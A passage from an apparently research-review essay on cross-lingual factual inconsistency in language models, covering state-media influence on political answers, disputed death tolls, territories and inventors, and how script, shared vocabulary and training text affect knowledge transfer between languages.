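so the more the representations differ between languages, the more the answers scatter. Differences in representation are what other researchers blame for the gap in the first place. The errors come out unbiased only because the model assumes that, on average, the language-specific part does not affect the answer.

Names seem to be a large part of the problem. When Piratla and colleagues kept the names in a translated question in their original language, two Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70 percent of the lost accuracy. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) also reports more variance in low-resource languages, and small gains from giving a model the original name, mostly when the scripts differed. Restoring a name adds information, so these gains point to a failure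 to recognize names more than to chance in sampling. But a model can sometimes recognize a name without having seen its exact spelling. Gemini could answer a question about the Indian hill of Pavagadh in almost every language, although Piratla and colleagues found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

Calderon and colleagues' work suggests how scatter in a model's answers may be connected to its access to stored facts. The researchers had a model complete the passage a fact came from to test whether it had stored the fact, and asked it ordinary questions to test whether it could recall the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia but, without reasoning first, failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recalled many of these facts, and their correct answers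 became more consistent from one attempt to the next.

The two descriptions can apply to the same behavior. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as recalled only if more than half of the gradable answers to each question about it are right. If a model answers 1992 in 45 percent of attempts and splits the rest among other years, they would record a failure of recall, while Piratla and colleagues would record an unbiased answer given with low confidence.

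## The view that the model repeats different accounts from different sources

A model may give different answers in different languages because the people whose writing it learned from disagree. Russians tend to credit Alexander Popov with inventing the radio, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. A model that learned both accounts could give each one in the language it came from, however well its storage works. The three explanations so far instead treat a disagreement between languages as a fault in how the model stores, retrieves or weighs a fact.

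Training encourages this. For a given question, let $f_\ell(a)$ be the share of the relevant training text in language $\ell$ that gives answer *a*, and let $p_\ell(a)$ be the model's probability of giving that answer in that language. Training reduces the average penalty

$$-\sum_a f_\ell(a)\,\log p_\ell(a)$$

which is lowest when $p_\ell(a)$ equals $f_\ell(a)$ for every answer. Suppose that 80 percent of Russian texts on the subject name Popov and 20 percent name Marconi, while in Italian the shares are 10 and 90 percent (invented numbers). At temperature zero, the best possible predictor would always name Popov in Russian and Marconi in Italian, and majority voting would have nearly the same effect. A single shared store wouldn't prevent this, because it could also record which account is usual in which language.

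If this view is right, a model's answer in each language should match what people have written in that language. Much of the research concerns political questions and measures how favorable an answer is. Two descriptions of a government can differ in tone without contradicting each other, so this research provides only indirect evidence about factual disagreement.

### State media in the training text

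*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of tone, combines six smaller studies. The first searched CulturaX, a public collection of multilingual training text, for Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning news that the state scripts or curates. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part, shared substantial phrasing with such media. That is roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, only about 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of this text.

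The second study tested whether commercial models had learned state-media text. Given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, the models produced the second half 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as for phrases from the general web. The team's follow-up, *Memorization Evidence*, reports higher rates for newer models. Some of the increase may come from the method, since the newer models could write longer answers and were told to continue the text without comment.

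Memorizing a phrase doesn't necessarily affect a model's other answers, so in the third study Waight and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B further on state-coordinated news. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese questions about Chinese politics were more favorable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Other Chinese media had a smaller effect, and general Chinese web text a much smaller one, so adding Chinese text alone does not explain the result.

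Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary by the researchers, gives an example in which more than tone changed. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, and the retrained one answered that China is a democracy. These answers contradict each other, although the question is about political classification rather than a date or a number. The researchers also warn that recently added documents influence a model more than older ones. The 80 percent figure therefore doesn't show how much the same documents matter when a developer mixes them into trillions of other tokens.

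The added text also made answers in other languages more favorable, especially in languages with similar writing systems. This spread should narrow the gap between languages, since answers differ less when the same account influences all of them.

### Asking about governments in two languages

Waight and colleagues then compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine human raters, who did not know which language each answer came from, judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. For questions that weren't about China, UC San Diego reports a rate no different from chance. The same pattern appeared in a further audit that used questions from real users. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports rates for individual models ranging from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent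 for Claude Opus.

The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, models described the government more favorably in the local language than in English. The difference was small in countries with the freest press, and sometimes slightly reversed. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages. The added-training experiment makes a causal interpretation plausible.

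The models in the original audits are now old. In a follow-up, *Model Audit*, the team tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 828 questions about six countries. They translated the answers so that a panel of six language models could compare each pair in a single language. In Chinese, every model was more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions. The team excluded questions that a model refused in either language, which removed more than a fifth of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If models refuse the most sensitive questions most often, the results underrepresent those questions.

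DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap, with the Chinese answer winning only 59 percent of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favorable to China. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore put every combination of model and language on one scale. Each combination *i* has a strength $s_i$, and the probability that a judge finds its answer more favorable than that of *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

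DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength on questions about China was about 40 times the average, so it would win about 98 percent of comparisons with an average competitor. A model can therefore be highly consistent across languages and still be one-sided.

The team also repeated the 37-country study on newer models, and *Cross-National Audit* reports the same relationship with press freedom. Independent studies mostly agree about China. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models became more favorable to China in Mandarin. The shift was about one-seventh as large in Portuguese, which is not the language of either side in the US–China disputes the study asked about, so most of the effect does not come from switching from English to another language. However, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) tested four models and found that changing the language did not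 significantly affect their stance toward countries.

### Training text or developer policy

A model may also favor one side because its developer trained it to. A base model has only learned to predict text, and developers turn it into a chat model through post-training, such as fine-tuning. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their chat versions. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They measured the preference in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

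Six of the seven base models were close to neutral when asked in English. Post-training moved the three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models toward it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most, from −0.15 to +2.91, where +2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training.

That conclusion seems right for Qwen's overall preference, but it does not explain the differences between languages. The table shows how far each model moved toward China when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English.

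| Model | Shift in base model | Shift in chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 8B | +0.13 | +0.61 |
| GLM 4 9B | +0.81 | +0.25 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.13 | −0.99 |

All seven base models moved toward China, by 0.32 on average (own calculation). The shifts are small, and two of the readings are doubtful: Mistral's base model gave almost no probability to either answer option, and GLM's may already have included some post-training. But we would expect shifts in this direction if Chinese and English texts describe China differently. The shifts varied so much after post-training that Bladon and Bent could not show that post-training had enlarged them overall. Post-training may largely determine how favorable a model is to a country, while some of the difference between languages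 exists beforehand. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences that this test does not reveal.

Comparing developers also helps separate the two causes. American companies have no obvious reason to make their models favor the Chinese government more in Chinese, so differences in the training text explain the audit results for GPT and Claude better than company policy does. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found framing in line with the Chinese state in 16.0 percent of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9 percent of answers to English ones, and the shift was nearly constant across model families. DeepSeek V4 Pro's favorable answers in both languages look more like a choice by the developer, though a different selection of training text could also produce them.

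*Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centered models, publishes the guidelines for writing their fine-tuning examples. On sovereignty disputes, the answer should be balanced and fairly describe "the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims", or else be a refusal. Refusals in general are poor evidence of conflicting sources, because they can reflect caution about the law instead. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board found that ten models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 percent for freer countries. Gemini 3 Pro showed this caution in nearly all of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia, where its reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch.

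### Death tolls, borders and inventors

Death tolls provide a clearer test of factual disagreement, since two different numbers for one event cannot both be right. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds, repeating each question 50 times per language. On average, the estimates were 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. In the attacker's language, the model was also more likely to deny the strike or describe another event. Many Turkish answers described the killing of 13 Turkish captives by the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, instead of the airstrike.

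Steinert and Kazenwadel's check of the press suggests that GPT-3.5 was not repeating each side's account. Death tolls in Arabic news reports matched those in a conflict database built largely from international media. GPT-3.5's figures in both Arabic and Hebrew were significantly higher than those in the Arabic press, so its Arabic answers were not copied from Arabic newspaper reports. The researchers think it confused the strikes with deadlier and better-known ones, or gave running totals for a whole conflict. Arabic text probably has more about such events, which could raise the Arabic estimates even if no Arabic source was wrong about the strike in question.

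The evasive answers in Turkish may be due to a lack of Turkish text about the strikes. Steinert and Kazenwadel found a Turkish news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. A smaller test of GPT-4, with ten strikes per conflict, gave results in the same direction, but that model is also long out of date.

Territorial disputes come closer to a real conflict between sources. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, wrote multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories, such as whether Ceuta belongs to Spain or Morocco, in English and the claimants' languages. For territories with a clear controlling country, let *C* be the percentage of answers that name it when the question is in its language, and *N* the percentage when the question is in another claimant's language. The bias score is

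$$\frac{C-N}{N}$$

For GPT-4, *C* was 76.9 and *N* was 63.2, a bias of about 22 percent. Some of this bias may come from the phrase "a territory of" in the question, which can refer to who controls a place or who has a legal right to it.

The bias fell to 10 percent when GPT-4 had to begin its answer "As a UN peacekeeper", and rose to 34 percent when it had to answer as a citizen of the claimant country. Without such an instruction, GPT-4 said in Russian that Crimea belongs to Russia, but added that other countries recognize Ukraine's claim. In Ukrainian, it said Crimea belongs to Ukraine. When answering as a peacekeeper, it said Ukraine in both languages. GPT-4 evidently had both accounts available in Russian, and the language of the question was one of several cues for which to put first. Not every dispute produced different answers in different languages. GPT-4 said the Golan Heights belong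 to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic.

Newer models often avoid choosing a single claimant. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages, and collected about 75,900 answers. The models named Popov in 85 percent of answers in Russian but only about half of those in other languages. They named Bi Sheng, who made movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, 19 percentage points more often in Chinese. They named Bell, Newton and Marconi almost every time in every language. Across all claimants, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of that person being mentioned by about 80 percent, after adjusting for answer length and other factors.

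Only 4.6 percent of the answers presented a single claimant as settled fact. The language mostly changed which claimants the model mentioned, so a Russian answer and an English one would usually differ because one left out a claimant the other included. A scoring program that extracted only one name from each answer could easily count this difference as a contradiction.

### When both accounts are in the prompt

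None of these studies controls what the model has read about a disputed fact. *Where's Waldo?* avoids this problem by putting the sources in the prompt. Its roughly 12,000 questions concern information recently added to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali Wikipedias but missing from the English edition. The model gets the English and non-English articles, with the same question in either language. In the conflict version, the researchers had GPT-5.6 insert a false variant of the fact, such as a different date, into the English article, so the conflicts are artificial. To keep the model's own knowledge from affecting the results, they used only questions that concerned facts later than its training text and that it got wrong in both languages without the articles.

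When the English article lacked the fact, the five commercial models found it in the other article about equally often whether the question was in English or the other language. Three small open-weight models did 12 to 18 points worse in English. When the articles conflicted, all eight models tended to give the account from the article in the question's language. On average, they gave the original fact 55.7 points more often when the question was in the language of the article containing it. Swapping the two accounts reversed this difference. GPT-5.5 then gave the original fact, now in the English article, 76.5 percent of the time in English and 20.4 percent in the other language.

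The storage and access explanations cannot apply here, because both accounts were in the model's input. The language of the question was enough to determine which one the model gave. Models plausibly treat conflicting accounts in their weights the same way, but the experiment doesn't test this. A person would have good reason to mention both dates, but a test that scores agreement with one original answer gives no credit for doing so.

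The researchers tried two remedies on the open-weight models, using only conflicts where the models showed the preference. Switching off the eight attention heads most associated with the preference reduced the gap of about 60 points by only 5, while switching off random heads reduced it by 1 or 2. A light form of fine-tuning nearly removed the gap, which fell from 63.0 to 1.5 points in Llama 3.1. The abstract reports this as a reduction of "up to 61.5%", but the figure is in percentage points. The improvement carried over to the swapped version, so the model had not simply learned to distrust English articles. However, this training requires someone to specify in advance which account is right, which is a problem for any attempt to train models toward agreement.

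### Ordinary factual questions

The view can explain everyday disagreements about capitals or birthplaces only if sources conflict on such facts fairly often. Wikipedia is the natural place to look, but there is little good evidence on how often its language editions contradict each other. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) checked summaries from other editions against English Wikipedia and found much less support for their claims than for those in English summaries. This measure counts a claim as unsupported even if the English article merely omits it, so it can't distinguish contradictions from omissions. Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, attribute inconsistencies between editions to volunteers writing and updating each one independently.

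Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimate that at least 3.3 percent of facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. Editions in different languages presumably conflict more often. But of the facts that Llama 2 got right in English or Chinese in Wang and colleagues' test, 38 percent were right in only one of the two. Even if 10 percent of facts had conflicting sources, that could explain at most about a quarter of those cases (own calculation), and the test consisted largely of facts that are seldom in dispute, such as which city is Canada's capital. The view explains even less of the inconsistency on ECLeKTic, which uses articles that exist in only one language edition, so there is usually no conflicting article for a model to repeat.

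This view better explains disagreements about facts that change over time. GPT-3.5's conflicting answers about Lionel Messi's club had each been correct at some point, but its answer in Chinese and Japanese was outdated. If the training text in those languages was older on average or had fewer reports of his transfer, the model may have repeated its sources accurately in every language. Researchers could test this by comparing facts that changed shortly before a model's training cutoff with similar facts that stayed the same. If this view is right, the model's answers should differ more across languages for the recently changed facts, and the outdated answers should appear in the languages whose training text was slowest to report the changes.

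## What predicts agreement: script, shared vocabulary or amount of training text

Within the same model, answers agree far more often for some pairs of languages than for others, and the four explanations differ on which pairs should agree most. If the model stores facts separately for each language, its answers in two languages should agree when text in both mentions the fact often, however similar or different the languages are. If the store is shared but hard to reach, agreement should be higher when both languages spell names alike, because the model can recognize the names more easily. If the model is less confident in some languages, its answers in its weakest languages should differ from those in all the others, whatever their script. If the sources conflict, agreement should depend more on culture and politics than on the alphabet.

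### Early correlations

RankC measures how similarly a model ranks candidate answers in two languages. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza compared it with several kinds of similarity between the languages themselves. Most of these similarity scores came from a database that rates language pairs from 0 to 1. German and Polish, for example, score 1 for geography but 0.14 for ancestry. To measure shared vocabulary, they split about 2,000 translated sentences into the model's tokens and divided the number of distinct tokens found in both languages by the number found in either. The table shows the correlations with RankC across 53 languages.

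| Similarity | BLOOM-3b | mT5-large | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Ancestry | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Geography | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Grammar | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Sounds | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Facts may spread between languages in a shallow way, through shared tokens. Russian and Ukrainian were BLOOM-3b's most consistent pair, but when asked where David Cameron worked, the model chose London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian. The two questions shared few tokens.

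Shared vocabulary could also raise RankC without any shared facts. "Madrid" is spelled the same in English and Spanish, so a model that gives the word a high probability in general will tend to rank it high in both. In Russian, the name consists of different tokens.

Their editing experiment shows that a shared alphabet is not enough for an edited fact to carry over to another language. After they edited BLOOM-3b in English to change Steve Jobs's employer from Apple to Microsoft, the model ranked Microsoft above Apple in Spanish and Vietnamese, but still ranked Apple well above Microsoft in Greek and Hungarian. Hungarian uses Latin script, and the names were the same tokens in all five languages. The most likely reason is that BLOOM's training data contained very little Hungarian or Greek text.

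*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) repeated the vocabulary comparison on four newer models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation averaged 0.69 for facts with English as the source language. But shared vocabulary explained less than 1 percent of the variation in accuracy for facts from Chinese or Japanese, compared with 69 percent for German and Spanish. This may be because Chinese and Japanese share so few tokens with most other languages that the overlap hardly varies.

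### Reading ability and script

These correlations do not separate script from how well a model knows each language. Bandarkar and colleagues tried to do so with five open-weight reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, on ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo. They measured each model's reading ability in each language with Belebele, a test in which the answer is in a passage, so the model needs no stored facts. They then fitted a regression, which for ECLeKTic gives

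$$P(\text{correct}) = 0.999\,R + 0.121\,S + \text{other terms}$$

Here *R* is the reading score from 0 to 1, and *S* is 1 if the question is in the same script as the source language and 0 otherwise. The other terms adjust for the model and for how hard the questions from each source language are. After these adjustments, scores were about 12 percentage points higher when the script was the same, and 13 points higher on MultiLoKo. Once the regression included script, it made no significant difference whether the two languages belonged to the same family, or even whether they were the same language.

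Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that the gap is primarily a script barrier, but reading ability predicted more of the variation than script did. Most reading scores were between 0.5 and 0.9, a range that corresponds to a difference of about 40 points in accuracy. Models usually read best in the languages with the most training text, so the amount of text probably still matters a great deal, even though the regression holds it roughly constant to isolate the effect of script.

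The data also separate script from language almost only for languages written in Latin letters. ECLeKTic has seven of these, and its only other languages that share a script are Chinese and Japanese, which share it partially. MultiLoKo pairs each of its other languages only with English. For Hindi or Korean, a question in the same script is therefore always in the same language. So the finding that the source language has no special advantage concerns Latin-script languages, and there is no test of, say, Russian against Ukrainian.

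The size of the effect is uncertain too. In the paper's simpler comparison on ECLeKTic, three models were only 6 to 7 points more accurate when the scripts matched. Average accuracy in the regression is 45 percent, but the models score between 18 and 28 percent in the paper's other ECLeKTic results, so the regression appears to use different scoring or a different sample.

### Giving the model the original name

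To find out why script matters, Bandarkar and colleagues made each model begin its reasoning with a sentence giving the question's key name in the source language. As a control, they used the same sentence without the name. The table shows accuracy on ECLeKTic, in percent.

| Model | Different script, control | Different script, with name | Same script, control | Same script, with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
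| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3 | 20.7 | 24.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1 | 28.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6 | 24.7 | 30.1 | 31.2 |

The paper reports an average gain of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 when they were the same. This supports the idea that models fail to connect two spellings of a name. But the name closed only 13 to 38 percent of the gap between the two kinds of question (own calculation), so most of the gap has some other cause.

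Even this gain may not come entirely from recognizing names. A name in Hindi script also shows which language the fact comes from, and Goldman and colleagues found that this information alone helped Gemini 2.0 Flash. The original name can also correct a bad translation, because rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script and the translated question may contain a spelling that nobody uses. Bandarkar and colleagues accept that this could affect their regression but argue that it doesn't affect the experiment with names, because the experiment measures a change in accuracy. This argument is not convincing, since restoring the original name would help most where the translated name was worst.

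They also fine-tuned two models to consider what a name might have been before translation. In one training example, a Hungarian question asks when "Dzeelda" was released, and the reasoning works out that this probably means the video game *Zelda*. The examples, 599 for GPT-OSS-120B and 387 for Qwen3-30B, were meant to teach a way of reasoning, and their answers didn't have to be right. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 18.1 to 18.9 percent, and the paper reports larger gains for low-resource languages and different scripts. The 0.8-point gain could easily be chance, and the paper doesn't compare this training with the same amount of ordinary reasoning practice, so the result is weak evidence that the models had the facts and only needed to reason more about spelling.

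### Indonesian, Greek, Chinese and Japanese

Indonesian helps to separate the effect of script from that of ancestry, because it uses Latin script but is unrelated to the European languages. Its speakers also live far from Europe. In Goldman and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.0 Pro, knowledge transferred between Indonesian and the European languages about as well as among the European languages. The transfer score from German to Indonesian was 100 percent, although ECLeKTic has only 16 German questions. From Portuguese to Japanese it was 23.5 percent, which must be 4 of 17 questions (own calculation). Scores for single pairs are thus very uncertain, but the pattern across all the Latin-script languages is more reliable. This pattern is hard to explain by culture or language family, though Indonesian does have many loanwords from European languages.

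Liu and colleagues saw a similar division when they tracked OLMo-7B through training. Accuracy in Greek, a relative of English, leveled off early, as it did in Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Accuracy in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses Latin script, kept improving, as it did in French and Spanish.

Part of this advantage may arise when the model writes its answer. The English name of a city is often also correct in French or Turkish, so a model that fails to switch out of English can still be marked right in those languages, but it would be marked wrong in Greek.

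Chinese and Japanese are also unrelated, but they share many characters. Tokyo is 东京 in simplified Chinese and 東京 in Japanese. Goldman and colleagues found that transfer between these two languages was high compared with transfer from Japanese to other languages, and they attribute this to script. But China and Japan are also neighbors with a long history of contact, so there is probably more about obscure Japanese subjects on Chinese web pages than on Portuguese ones. Indonesian is better evidence for the effect of script because its results are the opposite of what we would expect from geography and culture.

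The overlap in script and vocabulary between two languages is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain differences that depend on direction. Gemini's average transfer score was 78.6 percent when Hindi was the source language but 59.6 percent when it was the target. One likely reason is that the model is weaker at reading and writing Hindi. Another is that the transfer score counts only questions the model gets right in the source language. If a model learns little from Hindi text, the Indian facts it gets right in Hindi may mostly be ones it also read about in English, which would "transfer" well.

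The amount of text about a subject also matters. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* reports that, in the experiment that removed facts from Persian training text, facts about people and things rarely mentioned in English transferred at close to chance level. Even facts about those mentioned very often transferred only in part.

### Removing shared tokens

A more direct test is to change only the vocabulary. Kallini and colleagues trained 24 small models, each on English and one other language. In some models, every token had a different identity in each language, so "Batman" in Spanish text was unrelated to "Batman" in English text. The words were still split in the same places and just as frequent. The researchers then fine-tuned each model in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in the other language.

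Without shared tokens, accuracy fell from 74.6 to 42.7 percent in Spanish and from 61.3 to 32.9 percent in Arabic. Guessing would give 33 percent. English accuracy hardly changed. When the Arabic model shared only the half of the overlapping tokens that were closest in meaning, it scored 61.1 percent, so a limited number of shared tokens with similar meanings was enough to preserve accuracy, even across scripts.

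These models had only 85 million parameters outside their token vectors, and the task tests a skill rather than factual knowledge. Real models also always share some tokens, such as digits. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) provide some contrary evidence. They replaced the name in English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" with its form in another language, and checked whether the model still gave the same answers. Script mattered more than family or region in most types of model. But XLM-V, which has a vocabulary of about 900,000 tokens and less overlap between languages, was slightly more consistent than the similar XLM-R, which has 250,000 tokens. So more overlap is not always better, perhaps because a large vocabulary can keep a name whole instead of splitting it into ambiguous pieces.

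### The same language in two scripts

Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so a sentence can change script without changing meaning. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) compared the internal features active in Gemma 3 models for 30 sentences in each script. On average, the two versions of a sentence shared 58 percent of the features active for either one. Unrelated sentences shared 28 percent, and paraphrases in a single script shared about 54 percent. In the largest model, the overlap between scripts reached 65 percent. A model can therefore represent the same meaning similarly in two scripts, at least when it has seen plenty of text in both.

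*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite for romanized text, meaning text converted to Latin letters. It found that the units most specific to Hindi differed almost completely from those most specific to romanized Hindi, and neither set matched the English one. But it selected units that respond to particular languages, so it measured the least shared part of the model, whereas Karne's measure covers all active features. In activation-patching experiments, *RomanLens* (2025) found that models represented concepts similarly whether the input was romanized or in its native script. Together, these results suggest that models have both shared representations of meaning and separate components for each script.

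How well a model handles a question seems to depend on whether it has often seen the words spelled that way, rather than on any advantage of Latin letters themselves. *Script Gap* (2025) had models sort health messages in Indian languages by urgency, and they did worse when the messages were romanized. Converting the romanized messages back to native script brought the scores to within 1.5 points of those for messages originally in that script. Romanization can also destroy information. As *Scripts Through Time* (2026) points out, Chinese words with different characters can become identical in Latin letters, so a poor result for romanized Chinese is weak evidence about the effect of script.

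### Artificial languages

Blum and colleagues measured whether facts transfer between languages, which none of these tests with two scripts does. They trained models with about 2 million parameters on invented facts about people's births and deaths, written in two artificial languages. The models recalled over 99 percent of facts in the language they had learned them in, but between 40 and 100 percent in the other.

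The researchers imitated a difference in script by writing one language in capitals and the other in lowercase, leaving people's names unchanged. The model read one character at a time. Facts transferred less well between the languages than when both were in lowercase. Transfer also worsened when the researchers made some cities more common in one language than in the other.

Blum and colleagues explain both results by what a model learns first. Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so the language of a sentence is a useful clue to the answer. If the language is easy to identify, as it is when the script is distinctive, the model learns to rely on this clue before it learns individual facts, and then represents the same fact separately in each language. Across training runs, the similarity between a fact's internal representations in the two languages correlated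 at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language.

These models are tiny, and the languages are only lists of sentence patterns. But people's names were identical in both languages, so unrecognized names cannot have caused the failures. This result could help explain why most of the gap remained when Bandarkar and colleagues gave models the original name.

### How well the four explanations fit

The evidence favors a mix of shared and separate storage. Latin-script languages seem to share much of what a model learns. Models do about as well in Indonesian as in the European languages, and the regression showed no detectable advantage for the source language, which is hard to reconcile with a separate store for every language. Across scripts, some failures occur because the model doesn't recognize a name, which is consistent with knowledge that is shared but hard to retrieve. Blum and colleagues'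 results suggest that other failures occur because the model stored the fact separately.

Lower confidence probably explains part of the effect of reading comprehension, but not why script still matters between languages in which the model's comprehension is equally good. Conflicting sources explain the pattern least well, but these tests mostly avoid disputed facts, so they could not have found much evidence for this explanation.

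Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so it could help show how much of the script effect comes from how models store facts and how much from how they retrieve them. Researchers could train a model on new facts in Cyrillic only, ask about them in Latin letters, and then repeat the questions with just the names in Cyrillic. If accuracy recovered fully, the model had stored the facts but could not match them to the names in Latin letters. If it did not, either the facts are tied to the script or some other part of retrieval is failing.

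## Does a fact learned in one language become usable in another?

Most of the tests so far use facts that a model may have read in several languages, so a correct Persian answer could come from English or Persian text. New facts allow a cleaner test because researchers can choose the language in which the model learns them. They can delete a fact from one language's training text, fine-tune a model on recent or invented events, or edit a fact directly. But the model has often seen a new fact only a few times, so if it fails in a second language, it may have barely learned the fact in the first.

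### Deleting people and places from Persian text

The experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* is the closest to ordinary training. Researchers took a small model trained on 187 billion tokens of English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to limit forgetting. They then tested the model on 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's place of death, Princeton. The model chose among five answers, and the wrong ones were chosen to be plausible, such as a country's largest other cities when the question was about its capital.

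The researchers repeated the Persian training with different sentences missing. The table shows Persian accuracy (%) separately for facts that each model got right in English and facts it got wrong.

| Persian training text | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| None (English-only model) | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Complete | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Without 8% of sentences, chosen at random from those irrelevant to the facts | 61.6 | 30.1 |
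| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Neutral sentences in place of those naming the subject | 35.6 | 19.7 |

The main result is the 39.9 percent in the fifth row, a gain of about 12 points over the English-only model's 27.5 percent accuracy in Persian on facts it got right in English. The 26.0 percent floor given in the Background covers all the Persian questions. With roughly 260 facts that the model got right in English, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance (own calculation). Better Persian alone doesn't explain it either, because accuracy hardly changed on facts the model got wrong in English.

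If facts that did not transfer were answered as accurately as the English-only model answers them, about one in six of the facts answered correctly in English had transferred (own calculation). This estimate is probably too low, because some correct English answers were lucky guesses. A model trained only on Persian got 32.8 percent of the English questions right. If guesses succeed that often, about a third of the known facts transferred. The researchers' conclusion that transfer is limited holds under either estimate.

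Direct exposure to Persian text made a large difference even for very easy facts. When asked which country a city is the capital of, the model was right 96 percent of the time after training on the complete Persian text, but 48 percent after training on Persian text with the subjects removed. For subjects with one to ten million mentions in the English text, the transfer score was 82 percent with Persian mentions and 51 percent without them.

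Removing only the sentences that name both the subject and the answer did not stop the model from learning a fact. The researchers think the model learned it from neighboring sentences, such as one that names Einstein followed by one that mentions Princeton. Researchers who look only for sentences containing both names could therefore mistake direct learning for transfer between languages.

The transfer score also depends on the choice of wrong answers. On facts about Persian subjects, it was 25.0 percent with plausible wrong answers and 55.2 percent with random ones. Random wrong answers make the test easier because a Persian name suggests an Iranian answer. The 25.0 percent figure is very uncertain because it must represent 6 of 24 facts (own calculation).

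These failures do not show that the model stored English facts separately, because it had never seen the subject's name in Persian script and had to work out from the letters alone that it meant Einstein. Accuracy fell further when the neutral sentences restored the name without the fact. But when the test used questions instead of statements, overall Persian accuracy was about 3 points higher with the neutral sentences than without them. These sentences also give the model little information about who the person is. A list pairing the Persian and English spellings would better test whether name recognition is the problem.

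### Fine-tuning on Harry Potter and invented authors

Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less computation than repeating its training. In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with one pass through 4,348 English Wikipedia documents selected for their relevance to Harry Potter. They tested the models with 300 multiple-choice questions about the books' characters and spells in five European languages. They also fine-tuned models on English questions and answers about 200 invented authors. In both experiments, the models did best in English before and after the training. Chua and colleagues describe this as a knowledge barrier between languages.

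A lasting English advantage is weak evidence of such a barrier, because it was there before the training. A better measure is how much of the English gain also appears in, say, French:

$$\text{share transferred} = \frac{\text{French after} - \text{French before}}{\text{English after} - \text{English before}}$$

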